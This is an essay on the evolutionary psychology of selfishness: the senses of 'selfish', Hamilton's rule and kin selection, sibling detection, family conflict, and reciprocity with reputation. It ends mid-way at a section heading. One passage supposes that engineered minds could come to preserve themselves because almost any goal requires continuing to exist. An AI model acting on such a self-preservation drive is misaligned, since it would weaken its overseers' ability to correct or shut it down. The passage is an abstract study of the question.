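# The evolutionary psychology of human selfishness, and whether it applies to other kinds of mind

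## Four meanings of selfishness: genes, organisms, motives and conduct

Evolutionary psychology is the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. Researchers ask what problems human ancestors had to solve to leave descendants, and what mental machinery solved them. They have used this approach to explain why people mostly look after themselves, favour their relatives, compete for rank and fear death. If these explanations are right, what can we infer about a mind with a different history, such as that of an octopus, an organism from another planet, or an artificial system that engineers designed and trained?

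The word "selfishness" has at least four meanings, depending on whether it describes genes, organisms, motives or conduct. An evolutionary explanation of selfishness in one sense can leave the others unexplained. Two easy answers to the question of whether other kinds of mind would be selfish overlook these differences. One is that selfishness goes with intelligence, so any sufficiently clever agent will have it. The other is that selfishness is a leftover of evolution, so anything that did not evolve will be free of it.

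### Natural selection and adaptation

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals in a population differ, offspring inherit their parents' differences, and some individuals leave more offspring than others because of those differences. It needs no foresight, and a small advantage is enough to drive it. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a gene variant whose carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and each offspring is an exact genetic copy of its one parent. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 per cent per generation, and carriers make up half the population after about 140 generations.

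The third condition concerns reproduction, and survival matters only so far as it helps reproduction. In *Evolutionary Psychology* (1997), the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby give the example of a brain circuit that leads mothers to risk death to save their children. If the circuit raises the average number of offspring, it will spread even though it shortens lives. Cosmides and Tooby helped to found the field and supplied much of its vocabulary.

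An adaptation is a trait that exists because of this process. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, define it as a recurring feature of organisms, with a genetic basis, that became established because it dealt with a stable problem in the ancestral environment and so spread its genes better than the alternatives spread theirs. Many other traits are by-products or the result of chance. The ability to ride a skateboard, for example, is a by-product of the balance that people's ancestors needed to walk on two legs. Biologists look for signs of special design to distinguish adaptations from other traits, such as precision, economy and reliability in dealing with the supposed problem.

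That standard is easier to meet for an eye than for a motive. The philosopher William FitzPatrick warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* that modelling how a disposition could have evolved does not show that selection produced it in humans. The warning applies to most evolutionary accounts of human motives.

### Four senses of "selfish"

The biologist Richard Dawkins made one sense of "selfish" famous with his book *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In this sense, a gene is selfish if its effects on the bodies that carry it make copies of it more common. Genes have no aims, and the philosopher Samir Okasha notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* that Dawkins fully admits the word is a metaphor. Okasha adds that one can tell a selfish-gene story about any trait that evolved by natural selection. The story fits a gene for sharper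 eyesight as well as a gene for feeding one's sister, so it doesn't show whether the resulting behaviour is selfish in any other sense.

The metaphor is more informative when genes inside one body conflict. Tooby and Cosmides explain in the 1990 paper that sexual reproduction divides the genome into sets of genes that reach the next generation under different circumstances or with different probabilities. A change that helps one set spread may hinder another, in which case no single outcome is best for all the organism's genes.

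Biologists also call a whole organism selfish if its behaviour raises its own reproduction. The opposite is evolutionary altruism, which is behaviour that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction and raises another's. Neither term requires a motive, or even a mind. A worker honeybee is sterile, and when she stings a mammal she dies because the barbed sting tears out of her body. By the biologist's measure, her behaviour is about as altruistic as behaviour can be. The genes behind it are still "selfish", because they have spread by leading her to defend close relatives who are likely to carry the same genes.

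With people, the word "selfishness" usually refers to motives. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, by John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street has an instrumental desire to go there, because she wants to go only as a way to get the espresso. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A person is selfish in motive if her ultimate desires concern her own good, and psychological egoism is the claim that everyone's ultimate desires are always like that. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building. An egoist must say that Pam ultimately wanted some benefit to herself, whether or not she knew it. Psychological altruism is the claim that people have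 some ultimate desires for the good of others. Philosophers and psychologists still argue over which claim is true.

Finally, in everyday speech, "selfish" is mostly a criticism, meaning that someone put herself first when she ought not to have. A person who eats a lunch she was supposed to share is selfish because she owed some of it to someone else, though her desire may be exactly the same as that of a person who eats her own lunch and wrongs nobody. Biology cannot determine what people owe each other. Tooby and Cosmides (2000), in *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, insist that what counts as functional in evolution is independent of any human standard of morality, social value or health.

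### The mother who goes hungry

If a mother has only enough food for one, gives it to her child and goes hungry, nobody would criticise her for selfishness. If she wants the child to be well for its own sake, her motive is unselfish too. But she may still have acted selfishly in the biologist's sense, which depends on how many of her offspring survive. If hunger reduces the number of surviving children she has later by 0.1 on average, and the meal raises this child's chance of survival by 0.3, her expected number of surviving children goes up by 0.2. Doris, Stich and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, make the general point that parents who care for their offspring out of an ultimate desire for the offspring's welfare are psychological altruists but typically not evolutionary altruists. A gene variant that disposes mothers to behave this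 way will become more common, which makes it "selfish" in Dawkins's metaphor.

Small changes to the case can alter some of these descriptions without altering the others. If a second mother feeds her child only because she fears the neighbours' disapproval, her effect on the next generation is the same as the first mother's, but her motive is self-directed. An adoptive mother who goes hungry out of the same love as the first mother is an altruist by the biologist's measure, since the child she feeds is usually not related to her. If going hungry reduces the first mother's later reproduction by 0.4 of a child instead of 0.1, her act lowers her own reproduction overall and a gene for it would tend to die out, but her love for the child and the merit of her act do not change.

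### Why a trait spread and how it works

There are two good answers to the question of why the mother feeds her child. One is that women with a disposition to do so left more descendants than women without it. The other is that she heard the child cry, felt distress and wanted to help. An evolutionary explanation gives the first kind of answer, an account of why selection favoured a trait. The second kind describes a proximate mechanism, the process in body or mind that produces the behaviour now. (Biologists often call evolutionary explanations "ultimate" ones, which is unfortunate, because an ultimate desire belongs to the proximate mechanism.)

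The evolutionary explanation of a behaviour does not compete with the motive behind it, and much confusion about human selfishness comes from treating them as the same thing. A mother's behaviour can spread her genes without that being her goal. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call the mistake a confusion of levels, in which people take the supposed goal of evolution to be the goal of the organism. They later gave the example of a baby left alone in the dark, who cries because its brain has a design that kept ancestral infants from being eaten (Tooby and Cosmides 2000). The baby cries even in a suburb with no hyenas, and without knowing that hyenas exist.

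Separating these levels shows how selection might produce unselfish motives. Okasha reports Sober's argument that if taking good care of one's children is an advantage, parents who really care about them may well leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to, so genuine concern for another person can spread. This argument establishes that selection could have produced such concern in humans, but not that it did, since a parent could also take good care of a child out of fear or pride.

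Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think the origin of a desire matters more than this sharp separation allows. As Doris, Stich and colleagues describe their view, a desire for another's good that a person acquired through reward carries a "taint" of egoism, since she has it only because it benefited her. They still count the desire as altruistic, but of a "non-classical" kind. Their proposal adds a question about where desires come from, but the mother's desire is still for her child's welfare.

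### Carrying out adaptations

An individual's inherited mechanisms guide her behaviour. Selection shaped those mechanisms in past generations, but it cannot guide her in the present. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, conclude that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes).

The taste for sugar is the standard example. Food was often scarce for human ancestors, and sweetness was a fairly reliable sign of nourishment, so liking sweet things helped them survive and reproduce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, writes in an essay on the site Read the Sequences that taste buds suited to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit now operate in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. Someone who eats the chocolate does so because she likes the taste. She is not trying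 to have more descendants, nor is she mistaken about how to have them.

Larger patterns of behaviour also suggest that people do not pursue fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, observe that many men will pay for sex that they hope is contraceptive, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. Across wealthy nations, the people who can afford more children choose to have fewer. Someone who thinks people do pursue fitness might reply that parents with few children can give each of them more, and could end up with more grandchildren. The need to pay sperm donors is harder to explain, since a donor gains offspring with almost no effort.

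Another objection is that the contrast itself is false. A chess program only executes instructions, yet we can reasonably describe it as seeking strong positions because its instructions achieve them. We can test such a description by changing the circumstances. A creature that pursued fitness would lose interest in sugar once sugar stopped being a sign of scarce nourishment. Humans still want sugar, and when they resist it they do so for their health or their looks. The objection is right that people have goals. Tooby and Cosmides think these are likely to be goals such as staying warm or protecting one's infant, and never fitness itself, which they think no computational system could hold as a goal.

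Unrelated children who were raised together in small groups in Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism against incest that treats long familiarity in the first years of life as a sign of kinship. The sign was reliable among hunter-gatherers, but in the kibbutz, outside the conditions in which the mechanism evolved, it led people to avoid suitable partners. Whether that helped or harmed their reproduction has no bearing on why it happened. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, makes the general point that a trait can be an adaptation, because of its history, without being adaptive now.

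Not all evolutionary biologists accepted this. Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that biology can explain widespread present behaviour only by what that behaviour currently contributes to inclusive fitness. (Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.) Tooby and Cosmides answered that present effects come too late to have produced a mechanism that already exists. They are surely right about causes, though researchers can still use measurements of present fitness to decide where to look for an adaptation.

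We can infer little about other kinds of mind from evolutionary theory alone. Even in humans, we cannot infer a motive from the fact that selection favours reproduction without knowing which mechanism selection built. A mind that selection did not build may contain different mechanisms, or similar ones for different reasons. Tooby and Cosmides contrast natural selection, which builds organisms only to propagate their own design, with engineering, in which people build machines to serve many different ends.

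### Motives that may part company

Self-preservation and self-interest usually go together in humans, but they could separate in other minds. Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps an agent in existence, whatever causes that behaviour. Self-interest is concern for one's own good. An agent can have either without the other. For example, a messenger may guard his life only so that the message arrives, and a patient in unbearable pain may want to die for her own sake.

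Natural selection can favour partiality to kin because relatives are more likely than random members of the population to carry the same gene variants. A mind that does not reproduce through genes has no kin in this sense, even if many similar systems exist, so any partiality towards them would need another cause. Seeking dominance requires rivals. A solitary animal can fight hard to survive without any interest in rank, and an agent could try to control resources because it needs them for a task, without caring about its standing among others.

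A human motive could also turn up in a mind with a different history, for example because it is useful as a means to other goals. An agent with almost any goal may have to keep existing to achieve it, wherever the goal came from. This reasoning applies much better to self-preservation than to love of one's relatives, which doesn't help with most tasks.

The motive of self-preservation could also be part of being alive, or of being an agent at all. If living things are systems that continually maintain themselves, then self-preservation would extend to every form of life, however it began.

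A process like natural selection could also act on other kinds of mind. Machines can vary, later versions can inherit features from earlier ones, and people or other machines may copy some versions more than others because of those features. When all three happen, the features that lead to more copying will become common. Where people choose what to copy, as breeders do with livestock, the feature that spreads may be usefulness to people rather than a drive to survive.

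## Kin selection: how selection among genes produces care for relatives

Selection can favour a mother who goes hungry to feed her child, because she may leave more surviving offspring. It can also favour a woman who goes hungry to feed her brother's children, even if she then has fewer children of her own. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why in 1964. The woman's nieces and nephews may carry the same gene variant that disposes her to help them, and if her help allows enough additional carriers to survive, the variant becomes more common. Biologists call this process kin selection.

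J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist, had already seen the main idea. He joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In 1955 he described a man with a rare gene that makes him jump into a flooded river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is his own or his sibling, it has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so such rescues save, on average, five copies for every copy lost. If the child is his nephew, they save only two and a half. Hamilton generalized this reasoning and showed that it also holds for genes that are not rare.

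### Hamilton's rule

According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a variant that causes helping if

rb > c

Here c is the cost, the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the benefit, the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene variants. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

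If a helper gives up one child so that the recipient can have three more, then b = 3 and c = 1. For a full sibling, rb is 1.5, which is more than c, so selection favours helping. For a half-sibling rb is 0.75 and for a cousin 0.375, so selection works against helping. Counting copies gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 people each have one copy of a rare variant, and each helps a full sibling in this way. People pass a given copy to half their children, so the helpers forgo 500 copies. Half of the siblings carry the variant. They have 1,500 of the 3,000 extra children and pass it to 750 of them, so the variant gains 250 copies. If the recipients are half-siblings, only 375 of the extra children inherit the variant, and it loses 125 copies.

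The rule follows in a few lines from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, give a short version of the derivation. If there is no mutation and each parent passes on its gene variants fairly, the Price equation is

Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) / w̄

The left side, Δp, is the change in the variant's frequency over one generation. On the right, wᵢ is individual i's number of offspring (strictly, the number of gene sets it passes on), pᵢ is the frequency of the variant within that individual, and w̄ is the population average of w. The covariance, Cov, is positive when carriers tend to have more offspring than non-carriers. For example, if half of an asexual population carries the variant, and carriers have three offspring each while non-carriers have one, the covariance is 0.5 and the average is 2. The equation gives a rise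 of 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, and three-quarters of the next generation are indeed carriers.

An individual's offspring may depend on its own genes and on those of the individuals it interacts with. We can describe this with a linear regression, which is the straight-line formula that best fits the data:

wᵢ = α − c pᵢ + b p′ᵢ + eᵢ

Here α is a baseline number of offspring and p′ᵢ is the average frequency of the variant among i's social partners. The coefficient −c measures how w changes with an individual's own genes when its partners' genes stay the same, and b measures how w changes with the partners' genes when its own stay the same. The last term, eᵢ, is whatever the line fails to fit, and it has no correlation with pᵢ or p′ᵢ. If we put this formula into the Price equation, α and eᵢ drop out, leaving

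Δp = [−c Var(pᵢ) + b Cov(p′ᵢ, pᵢ)] / w̄

Var(pᵢ) is the variance, a measure of how much individuals differ in whether they carry the variant. Finally, let r = Cov(p′ᵢ, pᵢ) / Var(pᵢ). This is the regression coefficient of partners' genes on one's own, or how steeply the one rises with the other. Then

Δp = (rb − c) Var(pᵢ) / w̄

Since the variance and the average are both positive, the variant spreads exactly when rb is greater than c. Here b describes help received, whereas Hamilton's rule is usually about help given. Okasha and Martens note that the two coefficients have the same value.

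### Washburn's objection

The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected in 1978 that all humans share more than 99 per cent of their genes, so if people help siblings because siblings share their genes, they should help everyone almost equally.

r measures how far a recipient differs from the average member of the population. If everyone carries a gene, no behaviour can make it more or less common. Helping random strangers also fails to spread a common variant that some people lack. If 90 per cent of a population carries a variant for helping, a carrier who helps a random stranger has a 90 per cent chance of helping another carrier, but that is also the share of carriers in the population. The benefit goes to carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, and only carriers give anything up to provide it. By the formulas in Okasha and Martens's model, in which each individual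 has a single copy of the gene, a carrier's full sibling is also a carrier 95 per cent of the time, while a non-carrier's full sibling is a carrier 45 per cent of the time, and the difference of one-half is r.

Selection cannot distinguish gene copies inherited from a recent common ancestor from identical copies with a different history. Dawkins pointed out in 1979 that the common reply to Washburn, that only the recently inherited copies count, therefore cannot be right as it stands. He imagined adding a few individuals who help only kin to a population in which everyone helps everyone. The newcomers' help goes disproportionately to their own type, while the original type helps both, so the newcomers take over. Recent ancestry matters because it makes relatives more genetically alike than average.

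Family is the usual source of positive relatedness in animals, but the equation only requires that the benefits of helping go to other carriers of the gene more often than they would by chance. Other processes can meet this requirement. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule* gives the example of "greenbeard" genes, hypothetical genes that give their carriers a visible mark and a disposition to help others who have it.

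### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of an individual's success, leaves out any offspring that the individual owes to others' help. Suppose a woman would have three children without any help or harm from others. She gives up one so that her sister can have three more, and she has one extra because her brother helps her. Her inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (1/2 × 3), or 3.5. The extra child doesn't count towards her total but adds 1/2 to her brother's.

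In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked this approach in a *Nature* article on insect colonies with sterile workers. They claimed that Hamilton's rule almost never holds, and that inclusive fitness is unnecessary because it gives the same answers as ordinary population genetics in the few cases where it works. The next year 137 biologists and other researchers, among them Cosmides, Tooby and Okasha, signed a reply in the same journal. They claimed that inclusive fitness "is as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself" (quoted in van Veelen 2025, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*).

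The two sides were partly talking about different things. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that both accept that kin selection occurs but disagree about what Hamilton's concepts explain. The derivation above assumes nothing about why b and c have the values they do, so it holds in every population where genes are passed on fairly. For the same reason, it predicts little. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if she wins more than 269 votes in the electoral college. Someone who knows enough to calculate r, b and c exactly could calculate the change in frequency directly.

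The regression can also give strange values when costs and benefits do not simply add up. Okasha and Martens consider pairs in which a helper loses C offspring and gives its partner B, and in which two helpers who meet each gain an additional D. Let C be 1, D be 3 and r be 1/2, and let 10 per cent of the population be helpers. If a random non-helper became a helper and its partner stayed the same, it would lose 0.85 offspring on average, because only 5 per cent of non-helpers have a helping partner. But the regression gives c = −0.1, as if helping slightly benefited the helper, because 55 per cent of helpers have a helping partner and these pairs influence the fitted line. The formula still gets the direction of evolution right, but c no longer measures how many offspring an individual loses by helping.

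Van Veelen proposes to let the rule vary with the biology. In this example, his version would keep the cost at 1 and give the joint gain its own term, weighted 0.55. He shows that a whole family of such rules, including one with no social term, always gets the direction of selection right. Hamilton's original rule does too, so this is no reason to prefer it. In his view, researchers should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and ask how an individual's number of offspring depends on its own behaviour and that of others.

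Birch defends the general rule as a way to sort explanations. If a trait lowers its bearers' lifetime reproduction and selection still makes it more common, other carriers must have benefited, and a biologist should look for whatever brings carriers together. He agrees with critics that an individual's inclusive fitness makes sense only if the effects of different helpers add up and do not depend on the recipient's genes. An alarm call breaks the second condition if the caller reveals its own position and so gains less from the calls of others. But if selection works on tiny differences, such as a 1 per cent higher chance of calling, the interaction between two such differences is around 1 per cent of 1 per cent and can be ignored. How often evolution proceeds in such small steps is still an open question. The answer affects how far we can trust exact thresholds, such as a gain to a full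 sibling of twice the helper's loss, but not the conclusion that selection can favour helping relatives even when this reduces the helper's own reproduction.

### How people recognise their relatives

Nobody can see another person's genes, so selection could only have linked helping to signs that accompanied relatedness among human ancestors. Some animals may need no such signs. Hamilton noted that if individuals stay near their birthplace, their neighbours are mostly kin, so indiscriminate help will mostly reach relatives. Other animals use physical resemblance. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* describes rodents that adjust their friendliness and aggression towards relatives even when they grew up apart. *Family ties*, an article on households and social networks, reports a consensus that humans and other primates rely mainly on association to recognise kin.

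In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) tested an account of how people detect siblings. They proposed that the mind estimates how closely related each familiar person is, and that this estimate affects both how much people help that person and how much they dislike the thought of sex with them. They expected the estimate to depend on two cues. The more reliable cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who is almost certainly a sibling. A younger child cannot have seen their mother care for an older sibling as a newborn, so the younger child's mind would have to rely on how long the two lived together while their parents were raising them.

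More than 600 people reported which siblings they had, how long they had lived with each, and how sure they were that they shared the same biological parents. They also reported how often they helped a given sibling, how much they would do for them, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped more, felt more disgust and disapproved of incest more strongly. These correlations were similar in size, as one would expect if they all depended on a single estimate of relatedness.

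Among older siblings who could have had both signs, seeing the mother's care correlated more strongly with helping the younger sibling than co-residence did. In 128 pairs, the correlation for seeing the mother's care was 0.32, and 0.22 after adjusting for co-residence. The correlation for co-residence fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after adjusting for the mother's care. These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in helping. Because 84 per cent of older siblings had seen their mother care for the baby, the comparison depends on the small minority who had not.

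Lieberman and colleagues found that co-residence predicted most of the answers even after they adjusted for people's beliefs about who their siblings were, which people learn by being told. Those beliefs predicted few of the answers after they adjusted for co-residence. Co-residence was also associated with helping and sexual aversion when people knew that the sibling was a step-sibling or adopted. Disapproval of incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with a sibling of the same sex. This is evidence against the explanation that children who live together for longer come from more stable or traditional families, which might teach stricter morals.

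This last result, which came from only 30 people, did not reappear in a later study. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent living with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, but found no such pattern for opposite-sex siblings. The researchers had too little data to explore the reversal, and they acknowledge that many earlier studies linked living together to aversion to incest. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families that combine children from different relationships, also found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. The evidence that growing up together matters is therefore fairly good, but the details of the proposed mechanism are less secure. Lieberman and colleagues caution that their data are correlational, and that some unidentified sign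 closely tied to the two they measured could be responsible.

### Enduring pain for relatives

There is plenty of observational evidence that people favour kin. Farmers in subsistence societies are about twice as likely to cooperate with relatives as with others, and people tend to leave their property in shares that roughly follow relatedness. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* reports that adults say they would be more willing to go to jail or give up a kidney for their own child than for a niece or nephew. But relatives also spend more time together and have more chances to return favours, and people give up nothing by saying they would donate a kidney.

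Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, therefore measured how long people would endure real pain to earn money for themselves or a relative. Participants held a sitting position against a wall, without a chair, for as long as they could. After about 100 seconds the pain in the thighs increases sharply. Participants knew in advance who would receive the money, and the longer they lasted, the more that person got. On different trials the recipient was the participant, a parent or sibling, a more distant relative such as an aunt or grandparent, or a cousin. The experimenters picked the relatives at random from lists the participants had drawn up, and excluded anyone who lived with the participant.

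In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p for every 20 seconds they held on. They held on longest for themselves, then for parents and siblings, then for relatives such as aunts and grandparents. They held on at least as long for cousins as for this last group, and the men held on longer for cousins. The second experiment paid 40 London students 70p for every 20 seconds and added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. Effort again rose with relatedness overall, though the students did not hold on reliably longer for themselves than for parents and siblings. Madsen and colleagues also ran a version among Zulu participants in South Africa, and concluded that people in both cultures made greater sacrifices for closer relatives.

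This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it does not test Hamilton's rule as closely as Madsen and colleagues suggest. A student who lasted 100 seconds in the first experiment earned £2 for a relative, which has no measurable effect on anyone's reproduction. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. In the first experiment, the difference between close relatives and the aunts and grandparents would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. People also generally know their siblings better than their aunts, so the results can't separate the effect of relatedness from that of closeness. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, though, relatedness affects behaviour partly through closeness.

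Biologists can sometimes estimate costs and benefits in other animals by measuring survival. Researchers who followed wild red squirrels in the Yukon reported in 2010 that mothers sometimes adopted orphaned pups. They measured the cost, c, as the drop in survival among a mother's own pups when she added one to the litter, and the benefit, b, as the increase in the orphan's chance of survival. Mothers adopted related orphans when rb was greater than c and never when rb was smaller.

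### Kinship by rearing and custom

Many anthropologists think this line of research misdescribes human families. Marshall Sahlins argued in 1976 that whom people count as near or distant kin varies independently of blood relationship, and that these categories govern how people treat each other. In some societies a man calls his father's brother's sons his brothers. In Arang Dak, a small horticultural community described in *Social Support and Network Formation in a Small-Scale Horticulturalist Population*, people give priority to ties by marriage where they have no stronger blood tie. Adoption can also make close kin of people unrelated by blood. The evolutionary psychologist Martin Daly and his colleagues replied in 1997 that no society classifies near and distant kin independently of blood relationship.

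Both could be largely right. Hamilton's rule states when a disposition to help will spread, and does not require anyone to detect genes or care about them. By 1987 Hamilton no longer expected to find an innate ability to recognise kin for purposes other than mating. If human ancestors mostly grew up with their relatives, selection could have favoured devotion to whomever one grew up with. Such a mechanism would make people love an adopted brother as much as a biological one, and feel little for a biological brother they had never met. The theory should therefore lead us to expect the anthropologists' evidence about rearing, once we separate why a trait spread from how it works.

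Help that follows custom is harder to explain by kin selection. A person may help a distant clan member because the community classes him as a brother, without having lived with him or seen anyone nurse him. People may extend feelings that first developed within the household to those they learn to class as kin, or they may just follow a rule that others enforce. Kin selection could explain why calling someone family affects people so strongly, but not why one society counts the mother's sister's children as siblings while another doesn't.

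### Conflict inside the family

The theory also implies that relatives should compete. The American biologist Robert Trivers worked this out for parents and children in 1974. A mother is related to each of her children by 1/2, so selection favours her moving food from one to another whenever the second gains more than the first loses. A child is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by 1/2, so selection favours the child giving up the food only if the sibling gains more than twice as much as the child loses.

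Suppose that when a mother stops nursing one child, its expected number of offspring falls by 1, but she can have another child sooner, which adds 1.5, so she does better by stopping. For the first child, a full sibling's gain counts half, or 0.75, which is less than its own loss of 1, so selection favours resistance. If the gain to the sibling were 3, as in the earlier example, selection on the child would favour giving way. The same child can therefore be generous or selfish towards the same sibling, depending on the sizes of the gain and loss. If the younger child has a different father, the conflict lasts longer, because the gain would have to be more than four times the loss before selection favoured giving way.

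Such conflict can begin before birth. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes how mothers invest heavily in their offspring during pregnancy and nursing, supplying resources largely according to need, yet the two sides still conflict over the exact amounts. An offspring that gets more by appearing needier has an incentive to exaggerate, so mothers' bodies may have ways of detecting false signals. The article presents this as a prediction, not a finding. The calculation also doesn't establish how much open quarrelling we should see in families, since one side may control the outcome so completely that the other gains nothing by resisting.

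### Partiality

In the calculations for both siblings and parents, selection favours mechanisms that lead people to act as if others' reproductive success counted for something, with a weight that depends on signs of kinship. For full siblings, that weight is half of what people give themselves, at least when costs and benefits are additive. A variant that made people treat only their own reproduction as important would lose ground to one that led them to forgo one child so that a sister could have three more. We should therefore expect humans to be partial rather than egoistic, though the rule leaves open which motives lie behind the partiality.

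Partiality toward relatives can harm other people. A man who would hold a painful position for his sister may also give her a job that a better-qualified stranger deserved. Kin selection also cannot explain why anyone would make a sacrifice for a stranger, because when relatedness is zero, rb is zero however large the benefit.

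## Cooperation and rank among people who are not relatives

People lend tools to neighbours, share meat with other families and sometimes return a stranger's wallet. To explain cooperation between non-relatives, Robert Trivers proposed in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) that helping an unrelated individual can benefit the helper if that individual helps in return later. Suppose a hunter gives up one unit of reproductive success to feed a neighbour, who gains three. If the neighbour does the same for him next month, each ends up two units ahead.

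Trivers called this reciprocal altruism, although a helper who gets enough in return raises his own lifetime reproduction and so is not an evolutionary altruist. The difficulty is that a neighbour can cheat by eating the meat and giving nothing back, which leaves the cheat three units ahead and the hunter one unit behind.

### When repayment makes helping worthwhile

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton analysed this problem with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the other player. If b = 3 and c = 1, both get 2 when both help and 0 when neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. A player does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, so selection favours refusal if the two never meet again.

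If they may meet again, a player can make help depend on what happened before. The strategy called tit-for-tat is to help at the first meeting and afterwards do whatever the other player did last time. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two players will meet again. They then have 1/(1 − w) meetings on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 2 at every meeting, or 2/(1 − w) in total. Someone who always refuses gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant refusal if

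2/(1 − w) ≥ 3

which is true when w is at least 1/3. In general, (b − c)/(1 − w) must be at least b, so w must be at least c/b. We can also write this as wb ≥ c, which looks like Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if neither constant refusal nor alternating between refusing and helping can beat tit-for-tat, no other strategy can. With these numbers, both stop beating tit-for-tat at the same threshold, 1/3. But people who always help do just as well among tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by chance, and cheats can then exploit them. Cooperation also breaks down if both players know which meeting is the last. Neither has a reason to help then, so neither has a reason to help at the meeting before, and so on back to the first.

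Constant refusal is stable too, because a lone tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 at its first meeting with each of them and never gets anything back. But if w is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players can expect ten meetings and a total of 20 each, so a small cluster of them does better than the refusers if more than one in 21 of its members' partners also plays tit-for-tat. Relatives who live near each other could have formed the first clusters.

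Axelrod also invited experts to submit strategies for a computer tournament. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the 14 entries and had the highest average score. It won again against 61 rivals in a second tournament, whose entrants knew the first result. It never refused first, retaliated at once, and went back to helping as soon as the other player did. However, a single accidental refusal can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns punishing each other.

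Reciprocity requires only that individuals meet repeatedly and respond to what others do, so it can occur without shared genes or a brain. Some fig trees drop a young fig if a wasp has laid eggs in almost all its flowers without pollinating enough of them, which kills the wasp's offspring. In an experiment that Indrikis Krams and colleagues reported in 2008, pairs of nesting flycatchers could help either of two neighbouring pairs to drive off an owl. One neighbouring pair had helped them earlier, and the researchers had prevented the other from helping. Of 32 pairs, 30 went to the neighbours that had helped, two stayed at their nest, and none went to the neighbours that had not helped.

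Trivers thought that emotions regulate these exchanges in humans. Gratitude leads people to repay help, guilt leads cheats to make amends, and anger leads victims to withdraw help or retaliate. He also counted some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy as adaptations, since selection can favour cheating when others do not notice it. He thought everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies, and that the balance between them depends partly on the circumstances a person grows up in.

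### Reputation and the choice of partners

People also help those who have never helped them and may never do so. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, which *Altruistic behaviors and cooperation among gifted adolescents* describes as a favour returned by someone other than the recipient. People help those who are known to help others, so a good reputation is worth making sacrifices for.

Suppose people help everyone except those they know to be cheats, and let q be the chance of knowing another person's reputation. With the payoff formulas in *Dynamic utility*, a cheat gets 3(1 − q) on average from such people, while the helpers get 2 from each other. Cheating brings no advantage if q is at least 1/3, which is c/b, as with repeated meetings.

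A community also needs a rule for assigning reputations. If people get a bad name whenever they refuse to help, they have to help even cheats to keep a good one. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between groups with different rules, and one simple rule did well. Under this rule, people earn a good name by helping those who have a good name or refusing to help those who have a bad one, and they earn a bad name by doing the opposite. The model assumes that people can find out how others have behaved, which is easier in a village than in a large city.

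When people can choose their partners, a person may need to be more generous than average to be chosen. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer found in 2007 that people gave more when an observer could see how much they gave, and more still when the observer would then choose a partner from among them. This competition can make generosity beneficial even if nobody punishes cheats, because people who seem stingy get fewer offers. It also gives people a reason to look more generous than they are.

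### What people do when selfishness is cheap

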